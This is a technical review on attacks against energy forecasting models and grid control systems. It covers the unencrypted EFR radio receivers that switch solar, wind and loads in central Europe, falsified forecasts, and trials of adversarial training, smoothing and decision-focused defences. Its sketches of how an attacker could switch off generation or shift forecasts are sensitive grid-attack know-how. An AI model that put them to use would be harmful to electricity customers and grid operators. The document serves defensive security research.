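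The operator, EFR, has three transmitters and about 300 customers, mostly energy companies, with receivers in Germany, Austria, Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia. The researchers' write-up, Positive Security's *BlinkenCity* (2025), gives the number of receivers as over 1.6 million, while the abstract in 38C3's *BlinkenCity* (2024) gives it as over 1.3 million. The system controls street lamps, solar and wind plants, heat pumps and car chargers. In a demonstration, the researchers disconnected a solar installation that was feeding about 2.5 kilowatts into the grid.

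The researchers' slides list two other uses that are closer to forecasting: switching between day and night tariffs, and weather forecasts for "predictive heating", which warms a building ahead of cold weather.

- **Tariff signals.** A false tariff signal would be an altered price signal of the kind that Anuebunwa and Pillai studied. The researchers showed that they could operate the receivers' switches, but they did not report a test on a customer's tariff.
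- **Weather forecasts.** The messages that probably carry the weather forecasts appeared to be encrypted, and the researchers left them out of the audit. The audit is therefore no evidence that anyone can falsify a forecast sent over this system.

Switching commands are more useful than forecasts to someone who wants to disrupt the grid. An attack that falsifies a wind forecast depends on the operator scheduling too few plants in response, while an attacker who can switch wind farms off needs no forecasting model and doesn't have to keep changes small enough to avoid detection.

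### How much power is at stake

Bräunlein and Melette estimate that the system controls 40 gigawatts of solar and wind capacity and 20 gigawatts of consumption in Germany. By their calculation, a sudden imbalance of 18 gigawatts could lower the frequency of a fully loaded European grid from 50 to 49 hertz, the level at which automatic equipment starts to disconnect customers. They cite a loss of about 3 gigawatts in Poland in 2021 that lowered the frequency by 0.16 hertz. If the effect grew in proportion, a loss six times as large would lower it by 0.96 hertz, close to the 1 hertz they calculated.

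The 60-gigawatt total is less certain. Neither EFR nor the German regulator has an official figure. The wind estimate of 20 gigawatts comes from five companies that EFR had named as customers, and the researchers could not confirm that all five still use the system. The total also includes equipment that never all runs at full power at the same time. Solar panels, which make up 20 gigawatts, produce nothing at night, while half of the controllable consumption is storage heating, which draws power mostly on winter nights.

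An attacker would also have to drown out the real transmitters over a large area or take control of them. The researchers call drowning them out the biggest challenge and think a hostile state would more likely try to take control. Albert Moser, a professor at RWTH Aachen University whom Der Spiegel consulted, agreed that an attack of this size could cause a Europe-wide outage. His agreement supports the estimate of the consequences but doesn't show that the attack is feasible.

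### The operator's reply

Der Spiegel's article on the audit includes statements from EFR. The researchers say that when they contacted the company in September 2024, it told them it already knew about the missing encryption, which university researchers had identified in 2013. EFR said it had developed an encrypted version by 2015, but no customer would pay for it. It also said that very large plants should not be using these receivers, although the researchers had found a solar park where four of them controlled about 80 megawatts. According to the researchers, EFR then told its customers to stop using them for such plants.

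After the researchers announced their talk, a lawyer for EFR warned them of "severe personal consequences", and shortly before the talk the company publicly denied that the attack was possible. According to Positive Security, the lawyer had conceded in an earlier letter that the attack could work with many suitable transmitters more than 200 metres high. The two positions may differ mainly over whether anyone could realistically build such transmitters.

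The researchers recommend replacing the radio system with Germany's new smart-meter system, which encrypts its messages. The rollout was due to start in January 2025 and take about seven years, but the largest plants would not begin switching until 2028. The researchers argue that those plants should go first, since a few hundred of them account for much of the risk.

### Platforms and feeds run by other companies

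Many battery owners let an outside company control their battery and trade its output through a cloud platform. Several of these platforms control hundreds of megawatts across sites owned by different firms. Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* reports estimates by Rafael Narezzi, head of the security firm Centrii, that an attacker would need 400 one-site battery units in Great Britain, or 29% of the fleet, and 1,500 in Texas. The same article gives an estimate that 11 to 21 units could destabilise a regional grid, and nobody has reconciled the figures. These are model results, and no such attack has happened.

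The login that lets a company trade a battery's output also lets it charge and discharge the battery. Cramer's attacker had to alter load forecasts to push a battery into bad trades, but someone with this login could make those trades directly.

Attackers could also exploit platforms that collect output readings from inverters, the devices that connect batteries and solar panels to the grid. Forecasting models often take recent power output as an input. In Heinrich and colleagues' tests, the wind farm models probably resisted attack partly because the attacker couldn't alter that input. Access to a platform that stores the readings would remove this protection.

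Outside feeds can also stop without an attack. In May 2026, about 400,000 home weather stations in France lost their forecasts because of a commercial dispute between the brand, La Crosse Technology, and the company that broadcast the data, according to franceinfo's *Un matin, plus rien !* (2026). A factory whose only forecast supplier cut it off would also have to replace the missing forecasts. Xu and Teng's tests suggest that the damage would depend largely on what data it used instead.

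### Why an attack could pass for a bad forecast

It can be hard to establish whether an incident was an attack. After Spain's grid collapsed on 28 April 2025, a panel of 49 experts took until March 2026 to conclude that the causes were technical and there had been no cyberattack. The plants that tripped first had kept no usable recordings, so the investigators had to estimate what set off the collapse.

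A manipulated forecast would attract far less scrutiny than a national blackout. Forecasts are wrong every day, and few companies would open a forensic investigation over a 4% error in a load forecast, so a lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that attacks are rare.

To confirm an attack, an investigator would need both the forecast the supplier sent and the one the customer received. To prove that somebody had calculated the change, the investigator would also need the forecasting model. In the example with 24 temperatures, random errors would almost never all push the forecast the same way, but a badly calibrated thermometer that read 1°F too high all day would do so every time. A pattern of rises and falls that matched a model's positive and negative weights would be much better evidence of a calculation.

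### What authentication can and cannot prove

To authenticate a message, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message and attaches it. The receiver checks that the code matches the message. If somebody changes a temperature from 17 to 22°C in transit, the code no longer matches and the receiver can reject the message. With a digital signature, the receiver checks the code using a separate public key. Signatures suit a broadcast to a million devices because taking a device apart reveals nothing that would help someone forge messages.

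Encryption alone does not always protect messages from tampering. With some ciphers, outsiders can change parts of a message without being able to read it. The weather messages on the EFR system are apparently encrypted, but they may or may not also be authenticated.

Authentication can confirm who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true. If Météo-France had signed the readings from Charles de Gaulle, the false 21.9°C would have carried a valid signature.

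| How the data become false or go missing | Example | Does a signature help? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody manipulates the sensor | The suspected tampering in Paris | No |
| The sender falsifies the data before signing | Dayaratne and colleagues' dishonest household | No |
| An intruder controls the sender's systems | A hacked forecast supplier | No, if the intruder can use the key |
| Somebody alters the message on its way | Cramer's altered load forecasts | Yes |
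| Somebody resends an old, genuine message | Yesterday's wind forecast sent again today | Only if the receiver also checks a signed date or serial number |
| Somebody blocks the message | Xu and Teng's withheld weather data | No, though serial numbers reveal the gap |
| Somebody alters stored data | A poisoned training archive | Only if the company keeps the signatures and checks them again before training |

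Operators can guard against a false measurement by comparing it with others. Suppose five stations around a city normally read 16.8, 16.9, 17.0, 17.1 and 17.2°C, and an attacker heats the second sensor until it reads 21.9°C. The average rises from 17.0 to 18.0°C, but the median rises only to 17.1°C. The attacker would have to heat three of the five sensors to move the median far. The comparison works only if the stations are independent, so five feeds copied from one airport thermometer would offer no protection.

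### Which rules apply

In North America, a reliability standard called CIP-012 requires grid companies to protect data that their control centres exchange for real-time monitoring and assessment. The first version, in force in the United States since July 2022, covers unauthorised disclosure and modification. The second, effective 1 July 2026, adds loss of availability. The standard does not cover a day-ahead weather forecast that a control centre buys from a supplier, though it would cover a live meter reading sent between control centres.

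The EU's network code on cybersecurity for electricity entered into force in June 2024. It applies to organisations whose failure could disrupt electricity flows between countries, and requires them to assess their risks, adopt security controls and manage risks from suppliers. Its requirements take effect in stages, because many depend on earlier risk assessments. The supplier controls could cover a forecast supplier if a large grid operator depends on it, but a smelter that buys a price forecast is much less likely to benefit.

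Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to covering the attacks in the laboratory studies. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address where appropriate. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for systems used in critical infrastructure.

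Many energy forecasts probably fall outside Article 15, regardless of when it takes effect. In electricity supply, the Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component, meaning roughly that it directly protects equipment or people. A model that warns of a dangerous overload might qualify. A load forecast that helps an operator choose the cheapest plants is harder to classify, even though Chen and colleagues' simulations suggest that falsifying one could leave customers without power.

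## Trials of adversarial training

Some of the attacked load and wind models overreacted to tiny changes in the weather data. Adversarial training is meant to remove this false sensitivity by attacking a model during training. In trials on wind, solar and load forecasts, the results ranged from a nearly sixfold cut in the error under attack to almost no change.

### The training loop

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss on recorded data as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for the weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has done as much harm as the budget allows:

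minimise over θ: the average over all (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where no entry of δ is larger than ε. The maximum inside the brackets is an untargeted attack. Engineers can rarely find it exactly for a large network, so they approximate it with a few gradient steps and alternate between attacking and learning:

1. Take a batch of training examples, such as 64 past days with their weather x and true loads y.
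2. Calculate a harmful perturbation for each example, using the model's current weights.
3. Measure the loss on the altered inputs, keeping the true loads as the targets.
4. Change the weights slightly to reduce that loss.
5. Discard the perturbations and start again with the next batch.

The perturbations have to be recomputed each time because a model update can change which ones are worst. For example, if an update turns a positive weight negative, an attacker who was raising that input now has to lower it. In step 4, engineers can treat the perturbation as fixed. Xu and Teng justify this with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at the worst-case input.

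Engineers can also include unaltered data in the training. Heinrich and colleagues trained only on altered wind speeds, whereas Xu and Teng added up three losses. They computed one on complete data, one after blocking the weather inputs that raise the forecast most, and one after blocking those that lower it most.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

The effect on a linear model follows from the formula for its worst-case squared error. Write e for the ordinary error and S for the sum of the absolute weights, |w₁| + … + |wₙ|. Then

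(|e| + εS)² = e² + 2ε|e|S + ε²S².

Ordinary training minimises only e². The other two terms grow with S, so adversarial training penalises large weights, much as LASSO does.

Adversarial training can sometimes make a model more robust with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. In the example of the two neighbouring weather stations, replacing the weights of +50 and −40 MW per degree with +5 and +5 would barely change ordinary forecasts, but a one-degree attack would shift the forecast by 10 MW instead of 90 MW.

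In other cases the weight is large for a good reason. Suppose every day is 3°C warmer or 3°C colder than normal, load changes by 100 MW per degree, and other causes add or subtract 200 MW at random. An attacker can change the temperature input by 1°C. The table compares the ordinary weight with the weight that minimises the worst-case squared error.

| Training | Weight | RMSE without attack | RMSE under attack |
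|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 MW per degree | 200 MW | 300 MW |
| Adversarial | 70 MW per degree | 219 MW | 285 MW |

The robust model responds too weakly to real weather. On a warm day it adds 210 MW to the forecast instead of 300 MW. As a result, its error is 10% larger on ordinary days, though it is 5% smaller on days with an attack.

Demand changes a little when the temperature does, but step 3 trains the model to predict the same demand anyway. Image classifiers mostly avoid this problem, since a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat.

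The type of budget determines which measure of the weights sets the largest possible shift in the forecast. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) limit the overall size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) instead of the change to each input. They prove that the largest possible shift for a linear forecaster is then the largest singular value of the matrix that turns inputs into forecasts. For a single forecast value, this is √(w₁² + … + wₙ²), or 64 MW for the weights of +50 and −40.

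### What the trials found

Two of the trials used electricity consumption data. Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, predicted one household's daily average consumption from about four years of readings. Anand and Pappas forecast one customer's hourly consumption 12 hours ahead. In their main tests, the attacker had no fixed limit on the size of its changes but had to avoid setting off a detector.

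| Trial | Attack and budget | Error under attack, before → after | Error on clean data, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich and colleagues, wind output of Germany | Wind speeds altered by up to 0.15 standard deviations | 46.18% → 7.77% | 5.24% → 6.22% |
| Heinrich and colleagues, single wind farms | Same | 15.30% → 14.99% | 12.90% → 13.24% |
| Xu and Teng, city load | Up to six weather inputs blocked | Shift in forecast more than halved | 6.07% → 6.88–6.95% |
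| Krishan and colleagues, one-step attack | Inputs altered by 5–25% of their range | 0.117–0.375 → 0.085 | 0.076 → 0.076 |
| Krishan and colleagues, iterated attack | Same | 0.129–0.458 → 0.095 | 0.076 → 0.080 |
| Anand and Pappas, one customer | Limited by a detector or a fixed budget | No figure before; 108–225 after | 48.2 → 46.2–46.4 |

The rows use different error measures, so only the changes within a row are comparable. The wind figures are root mean square errors as a share of capacity, Xu and Teng's are mean absolute percentage errors, Krishan and colleagues' are root mean square errors on data scaled from 0 to 1, and Anand and Pappas's are mean absolute errors.

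### When the wind models would benefit

For a German wind fleet of 50 gigawatts, adversarial training would cut the typical error under attack from 23 to 3.9 gigawatts and raise the error without an attack from 2.6 to 3.1 gigawatts. The model also became much harder to steer, though a few individual attacks still succeeded. Its robustness score rose from 0.10 or less to between 0.46 and 0.67 when the attacker aimed for a range of output, and from 0.01 or less to at least 0.69 when the attacker aimed for a particular shape.

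Adversarial training increases forecast error on ordinary days and benefits the operator only during an attack. If costs are proportional to the error, retraining the national model is worthwhile when attacks affect more than about 2.5% of forecasts, or nine days a year. If costs grow with the square of the error, two days a year are enough.

Retraining the wind farm models raised their error without an attack by 0.34 percentage points and lowered their error under attack by 0.31. By the same calculation, retraining would reduce average error only if attackers altered at least about half of all forecasts. This fits the linear examples, because the farm models had little false sensitivity to remove.

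### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Xu and Teng report that their defence raised forecast error by 1%, measured in percentage points. Relative to the original error of 6.07%, the increase was 13% to 15%. They measured the defence's benefit by how far an attack moved each model's forecast from its own unattacked forecast, not from the true load, so a model could do well partly by responding less to the weather.

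The researchers gave equal weight in training to attacks that raise the forecast and attacks that lower it. They suggest giving more weight to attacks that raise it, because the training had to balance two attacks of unequal strength. An operator worried about power cuts might prefer to give more weight to attacks that lower it, since forecasts that were too low did the most harm in Chen and colleagues' simulations.

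Other trials found little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered data. Krishan and colleagues found that error stayed the same or rose by 5%. Anand and Pappas found that it fell by about 4%, which they attribute to less overfitting. This is plausible because a penalty on large weights can stop a model from fitting noise. But they trained an ordinary model first and then trained it further on altered data, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. They could check this by giving the ordinary model the same amount of extra training on unaltered data.

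Their results on other data raise a similar doubt. On river flows, retraining lowered the model's error under attack from 12.1 to 10.1, but it lowered the error on clean data more, from 10.6 to 7.4. The attack therefore added more error after retraining (2.8) than before (1.4).

The solar trials also disagree. Tang found that training against an iterated attack gave only "limited protection" in forecasting. In *FEMUS-Nowcast*, Tusher, Rahman and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict sunlight in the very near future from photographs of the sky, and reported no loss of accuracy in any of their scenarios. They criticised an earlier solar study, apparently by Tang and colleagues, for accepting a loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs without trying other ways of training.

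Tusher and colleagues also found that their retrained model withstood two iterated attacks in an additional check. In their main tests, however, the one-step attack did the most damage, more than the iterated attack PGD. An iterated attack should normally do at least as much damage as a one-step attack with the same perturbation budget, so their PGD attack may have used poorly chosen steps or been hindered by gradient masking. If the two additional attacks had the same problem, withstanding them is weaker evidence that the model is robust.

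In *Research on adversarial attack and defense of photovoltaic power prediction*, Zhou (2025) trained a solar forecasting model against one-step perturbations that are correlated over time. Correlating them is sensible because altered weather data are easier to spot when they jump up and down between readings.

These trials measured forecast errors, not decision losses, so it is unclear what any lost accuracy would cost a factory or a battery trader.

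### Retraining detectors of manipulated demand

Some detectors contain a forecasting model, so engineers can retrain them too. In *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, Madabhushi and Dewri studied a detector that predicts a household's consumption from its previous 60 readings, usually one per minute, and raises an alarm when actual consumption is far from the prediction. The attacker hacks appliances and switches them on to strain the grid, so the extra consumption is real.

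The detector fails if its forecast follows the surge. In one test, the attack added 12 kilowatts from 3 to 6 am. The simplest of the three networks soon predicted the higher level, which left almost no gap to detect.

Madabhushi and Dewri altered only the latest reading, by 4 to 13 kilowatts, in 5% of the training examples, and kept the true next reading as the target. They chose changes meant to reduce the forecast error, whereas attacks usually aim to increase it. Their method therefore does not solve the min-max problem, although it uses the same gradient calculations. The table shows average results for sudden surges in the main dataset.

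| Network | Attacks detected, before → after | False alarms, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward | 55% → 99% | 48% → 5% |
| LSTM, one-step training | 51% → 95% | 44% → 12% |
| LSTM, PGD training | 51% → 56% | 44% → 39% |
| Convolutional LSTM | 96% → 96% | 6% → 5% |

The simple network improved most, and results on households in Mexico and Norway were similar. But this network improved almost as much when the researchers added random surges without calculating gradients, so most of its benefit did not depend on training with the worst surges. Random surges helped the LSTM less than one-step training did, and they made the convolutional LSTM worse.

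The averages cover attacks of 1 to 100 kilowatts on a single home, many of which are too large to be realistic. Gradual increases were harder to detect, and the retrained simple network caught about 80% of them. The retrained networks also tended to underpredict consumption, which could cause false alarms when a family switches on several appliances.

A false alarm rate of 5% would be a serious problem, because it means about 70 false alarms a day for a home with minute-by-minute readings. The rate could be higher even without an attack, because the researchers set the simple network's threshold so that a fifth of its validation scores exceeded it. The detector divides each error by the average of past errors, so large surges raise that average and make later alarms less likely.

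### Protection against other attacks

Shi and colleagues warn that adversarial training can overfit known attacks, leaving a model vulnerable to different ones. The wind trial is partly reassuring because the national model also resisted attacks aimed at a particular false forecast, although Heinrich and colleagues had trained it only against untargeted attacks. Similarly, Xu and Teng's model trained with zeros in place of blocked inputs performed well when averages replaced those inputs, even better than the model trained with averages.

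Both trials kept the attacker's budget the same in training and testing. In a linear model, halving the sum of the absolute weights halves the harm at any budget, so protection weakens gradually as attacks get larger. This is not guaranteed in a neural network. Krishan and colleagues also tried perturbing a network's internal gradients during training. On hard-disk failure data, they set the perturbation size to 7, the average size of the attacks they expected. Against a one-step attack of size 3, the resulting network's error was 0.142, compared with 0.124 for the undefended network. The method worked better on the household data, but less well than adding altered examples to the training set.

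A related danger is robust overfitting, in which the error under attack keeps falling on the training data while it rises on new data. Engineers can check for this by attacking a separate validation set during training, and stop when the error on that set starts to rise. Xu and Teng's results are weak evidence about robust overfitting. They kept the weights that did best on the test set. They also split the hours between training and testing at random, so the hours just before and after a test hour were often in the training data. The errors could be higher on data from a new year.

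### Computing time

Heinrich and colleagues used 100 attack steps for every training example. Each step needs about as much computing as an ordinary update, so training takes roughly 100 times as long. Xu and Teng solved an optimisation problem for each of their 32,000 hourly records. One pass through the data took half an hour on one processor and 1.7 minutes when they ran many problems in parallel. At the faster speed, their 150 passes would take a little over four hours.

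That is practical for a small load model that an operator retrains every few months, and the finished model forecasts as quickly as before. Anand and Pappas saved time by starting from a trained model and using batches of 1,000 examples, about 3% of the data. Shi and colleagues' objection about the computation required is stronger for large pretrained forecasting models. In their scenario the defender can't change the model's weights, which rules out adversarial training regardless of how much computation it needs.

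### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A fair test lets the attacker calculate new perturbations against the retrained model. Heinrich and colleagues did this using the retrained model's gradients, with enough steps that doubling the number would not make the attack more successful. Gradient masking could still hide the model's weaknesses from such an attack. Xu and Teng's solver avoids this problem because it doesn't follow gradients. Their network was small enough for a solver, but the 34-layer wind network is probably too large.

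Krishan and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They added altered examples to the training data but did not recalculate them as the model learned. They also appear to have tested the new model on perturbations designed for the original model. This would help explain why the new model's error stayed so close to normal even though the perturbations were as large as a quarter of each input's range. Zhang and Sikdar's retrained detectors of false household forecasts had the same weakness.

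Anand and Pappas built a different kind of attack that would make a good test for retrained models. The attacker multiplies all recent consumption readings by the largest factor the detector allows. This requires an estimate of future consumption and the detector's threshold, but no gradients or access to the model. The attack caused at least 33% more error than a gradient attack with very small steps. On three datasets from outside the energy sector, they reported its effect only on models without adversarial training.

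Adversarial training may not help much against this attack, because the forecasting model responds correctly to its inputs. If a customer's consumption really had been 20% higher for the past three days, a good forecast for tonight would be higher too, so a model trained to ignore such a rise would also ignore a real one.

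## Trials of other robust training methods

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks computed during training. Researchers have also tried averaging many plausible models, adding random noise to the inputs, and training a forecaster to minimize the cost of the schedules based on its forecasts.

### Averaging many plausible models

Ordinary training settles on one set of weights, even though very different sets may fit the data about equally well. Bayesian training instead estimates how plausible each set of weights θ is:

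p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) · p(θ),

where p(θ) is its plausibility before anyone looks at the data. The forecast is then the average over M sets, drawn in proportion to their plausibility:

forecast(x) = [f(x; θ₁) + … + f(x; θ_M)] / M.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues, in *Using Bayesian Deep Learning to Capture Uncertainty for Residential Net Load Forecasting*, used Bayesian networks to measure how uncertain a forecast is. These networks average the forecasts of models with different weights, which can also make a forecast harder to attack. The example of the two neighbouring weather stations shows this, and the table gives three models' weights in megawatts per degree.

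| Model | Weight, station 1 | Weight, station 2 | Both rise by 1 degree | Worst attack of 1 degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +50 | −40 | +10 MW | 90 MW |
| B | −35 | +45 | +10 MW | 80 MW |
| C | 0 | +10 | +10 MW | 10 MW |
| Average of the three | +5 | +5 | +10 MW | 10 MW |

The data can't show which model is right, because all three give the same forecasts in ordinary weather. Their forecasts differ only for the unusual combinations of inputs an attacker would use, and averaging cancels their errors there. Accuracy on unaltered data needn't suffer, because the squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of its members. But if every plausible model had weights close to +50 and −40, averaging them would change little.

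*Robust Load Forecasting towards Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Learning* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2022) proves that its version of Bayesian training makes load forecasts more robust to attacks with various aims without making them less accurate. Calculating the plausibility of every set of weights is impractical for a neural network, so the paper also develops a faster approximation. In experiments, the approximation was more robust than four other recent methods and as accurate as before without an attack. Forecasting takes longer, though, because averaging over 50 sets of weights requires 50 forecasts.

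Xu and Teng describe this work as guaranteeing robustness. The proof shows that one model is more robust than another but, unlike randomised smoothing, doesn't set a limit on how far an attacker can move the model's forecast.

### Forecasting through noise

To smooth a forecast, an operator adds random noise to the inputs, runs the model, repeats this many times with fresh noise and averages the results:

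g(x) = average of f(x + ζ), where each entry of ζ is normal noise with standard deviation σ.

If a network forecasts 7,000 MW below 20°C and 8,000 MW above it, an attacker who raises the temperature input from 19.9 to 20.1°C moves the forecast by 1,000 MW. With noise of σ = 2°C, about half of the noisy temperatures fall on each side of 20°C both before and after the attack, so the smoothed forecast moves by only 40 MW.

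Smoothing does nothing for a linear model, because the noisy forecasts that are too high cancel those that are too low. If forecasting networks are as close to linear as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, smoothing alone won't help them much.

### How far a smoothed forecast can move

The noisy inputs form a cloud around the true input. An attack shifts the cloud, but the old and new clouds overlap, and in the overlap the model gives the same forecasts as before. Only the part outside the overlap can change the average. If every individual forecast lies between a and b, then

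|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ (b − a) · [2Φ(‖δ‖ / 2σ) − 1].

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and ‖δ‖ is the overall size of the attack, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). In the 20°C example, ‖δ‖/2σ is 0.05 and the bound is 1,000 × 0.04 = 40 MW, which equals the change that occurred.

The bound is much less useful with many inputs. In a hypothetical example, an attacker can change each of the 24 hourly temperatures by 1°F, so ‖δ‖ is √24, or 4.9°F. The operator keeps all forecasts between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, the normal range of Swiss demand in Chen and colleagues' data.

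| Noise (σ) | Largest possible change in the forecast |
|---|---|
| 1°F | 2,957 MW |
| 5°F | 1,127 MW |
| 20°F | 292 MW |

With 1°F of noise, the bound is almost the whole 3,000 MW range. Noise of 20°F gives a useful bound but blurs the difference between a mild day and a hot one. The German wind model, with 42,500 wind speeds per hour and a budget of 0.15 standard deviations, would need noise of about 31 standard deviations just to bring the bound down to 38% of the range.

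Two published bounds use similar reasoning for probabilistic forecasts, which give a probability for each possible outcome. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, bound how fast the forecast distribution can change, but only for vanishingly small attacks. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, proved a bound for attacks of any size. Under their bound, the probability of staying below any given level changes by at most √d · ‖δ‖/σ, where d is the number of series in the forecast, ‖δ‖ is the size of the attack and σ is the noise level. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once ‖δ‖ exceeds σ/√d. With their ten series and 10% noise, changing a single reading by a little over 3% exceeds that limit.

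### What the bound does not promise

The bound limits how far the forecast can move but doesn't make it accurate. A model that predicts 8,000 MW every day satisfies any such bound. The bound also applies to the exact average over all possible noise, not to an estimate from a finite sample. With 100 noisy forecasts, an estimated probability of 30% has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points.

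A guarantee that limits how far an attack can move a forecast does not limit the cost of a decision based on that forecast. Suppose a factory must run for one of two hours. The unaltered price forecast is €49 and €51, and the true prices are €20 and €80. An attacker who moves each forecast price by €2 makes the factory run in the second hour and pay €60 more, even though a guarantee that no price forecast can move by more than €2 would still hold. Limiting the decision loss would also require a limit on the ordinary forecast error, which no robustness method provides.

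### Smoothing on electricity data

Yoon and colleagues tested smoothing on DeepAR, a recurrent network that generates many possible futures. The attacker used gradients to alter a customer's past consumption readings. They measured an attack's size as the square root of the sum of the squared relative changes, so an attack of size 0.4 could change each of 96 hourly readings by about 4%, and one of size 1.0 by about 10%. The table shows the forecast error for the next hour as a share of consumption.

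| Attack size | Ordinary model | Smoothing only | Noise in training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| 0.4 | 32.0% | 32.0% | 16.5% | 16.1% |
| 1.0 | 55.5% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 40.3% |

Smoothing alone made no difference under attack, whereas adding 10% noise to the training data halved the error at moderate attack sizes. A linear model suggests why. Training it on noisy inputs minimises, on average,

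e² + σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²),

where e is the ordinary error. The second term penalises large opposite weights such as +50 and −40, much as adversarial training does, but the engineer doesn't have to calculate any attacks.

Smoothing did help on road-traffic data, where Yoon and colleagues used five times as much noise. It reduced the next-hour error from 56% to 49% under an attack of size 1.0, but raised it from 15% to 20% without an attack. The lower noise level on the electricity data probably explains why smoothing didn't reduce accuracy there, and perhaps also why it helped so little. Even the guarantee is very weak at that noise level. By the overlap argument, a probability could still change by up to 95 percentage points under an attack of size 0.4.

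In another test, falsifying only the latest reading by doubling it shifted the ordinary model's later forecasts by 8.8%, compared with 3.7% for the model trained with noise.

Smoothing needs no retraining and adds little computing time to a model like DeepAR, which already generates 100 possible futures for each forecast. The only extra work is processing 100 noisy histories instead of one.

### Attacks through other customers' meters

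Liu and colleagues studied a model that forecasts electricity use for ten customers together. Their attacker tried to spoil the forecast for one customer by altering only the other customers' histories. This is possible because the model has learned from correlations between customers. The alterations could be very large, changing a reading by up to half of the largest past value.

The trials compared noise in training, noise in training combined with smoothing, and a form of adversarial training in which a second model learns to generate attacks while the forecasting model learns to resist them. The table shows results for an attack that picks customers partly at random. The score is the quantile loss, which measures the quality of the whole probability forecast (lower is better).

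| Other customers altered, on average | No defence | Noise in training | Noise and smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Up to 1 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Up to 5 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Up to 9 | 1.03 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

All three defences improved the forecast when nobody attacked it, but made it worse when the attacker altered one customer. Adding smoothing to noise in training gave no reliable further benefit. Adversarial training did best against large attacks by this measure. But under Liu and colleagues' other attack, which always alters the most useful customers, its average percentage error with nine altered customers was 125%, compared with 101% for the undefended model. An operator who only needs a single number for tomorrow's load might therefore be better off without adversarial training.

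### Training on the cost of the schedule

None of these methods accounts for what happens after the forecast. Suppose tomorrow's load is equally likely to be 90 or 110 MW, each megawatt of shortfall costs 100, and each megawatt of surplus costs 5. A forecast of 100 MW has the smallest squared error but costs 525 on average. A forecast of 110 MW has a larger squared error but costs only 50 on average, because the operator never runs short.

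Decision-focused training, also called end-to-end training, finds such forecasts by using the cost of the decision as the loss. Xu, Wang and Teng (2024), in *E2E-AT*, added adversarial perturbations to it. In their simulated grid, a neural network forecasts the load and one optimisation program sets the plants' output accordingly. Once the true load is known, a second program covers any shortage by cutting customers off and sends any surplus to storage. The total cost C includes generation, cut-off load and surplus, with cut-off load by far the most expensive. Training minimises the average of

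(1 − a) · C(x) + a · max over δ of C(x + δ),

where a is the weight on the attacked cost. The attacker here looks for the highest cost, not the largest forecast error. The review *Decision-Oriented Learning for Future Power System Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) cites findings that attacks aimed at decisions harm power systems more than random ones and are harder to spot.

### How a gradient passes through an optimiser

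To train on cost, engineers need to know how the cost changes when a network weight changes. The chain rule gives this as the product of three effects: the effect of the weight on the forecast, of the forecast on the schedule, and of the schedule on the cost. The second is difficult to calculate because the schedule comes from an optimisation program instead of a formula.

Suppose two plants must together produce the forecast load ŷ, and producing p₁ and p₂ costs p₁²/2 and 3p₂²/2. At the cheapest schedule, one more megawatt costs the same amount, λ, at both plants:

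p₁ − λ = 0, 3p₂ − λ = 0, p₁ + p₂ − ŷ = 0.

If the forecast rises by 1 MW, all three equations must still hold, which is possible only if p₁ rises by 0.75 MW and p₂ by 0.25 MW. Larger problems work in the same way. If z is the schedule and g(z, ŷ) = 0 stands for all its optimality conditions, the implicit function theorem gives

dz/dŷ = −(∂g/∂z)⁻¹ · ∂g/∂ŷ,

as long as the matrix ∂g/∂z has an inverse. Engineers can follow the same chain back to the weather inputs to calculate an attack.

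The method works for load forecasts even when costs are linear, because an extra megawatt of forecast load has to come from some plant. Training a smelter's price forecaster this way would require a smoothed version of the scheduling problem, like those Farhat used.

### When only the forecaster is robust

Xu and colleagues used 1,000 examples from a synthetic model of the Texas grid and scheduled power plants on a 14-bus test grid. The attacker could change each weather input by 1% to 3% of its range, and the attacks used in training changed inputs by up to 2%. The table shows the average cost, without a currency unit.

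| Training | No attack | 1% attack | 2% attack | 3% attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On cost, without attacks | 202 | 654 | 1,189 | 1,792 |
| On forecast error, with attacks | 397 | 677 | 978 | 1,278 |
| On cost, with attacks (a = 1) | 219 | 445 | 745 | 1,106 |
| On cost, with attacks (a = 0.5) | 203 | 439 | 790 | 1,247 |

Making only the forecaster robust nearly doubled the cost on ordinary days and gave no benefit against the smallest attack. By the break-even calculation used for the wind models, it would be worth doing only if 2% attacks affected more than about 48% of forecasts. For robust training on cost with a = 1, the threshold is about 4% of forecasts, although a 1% attack still doubled that model's cost.

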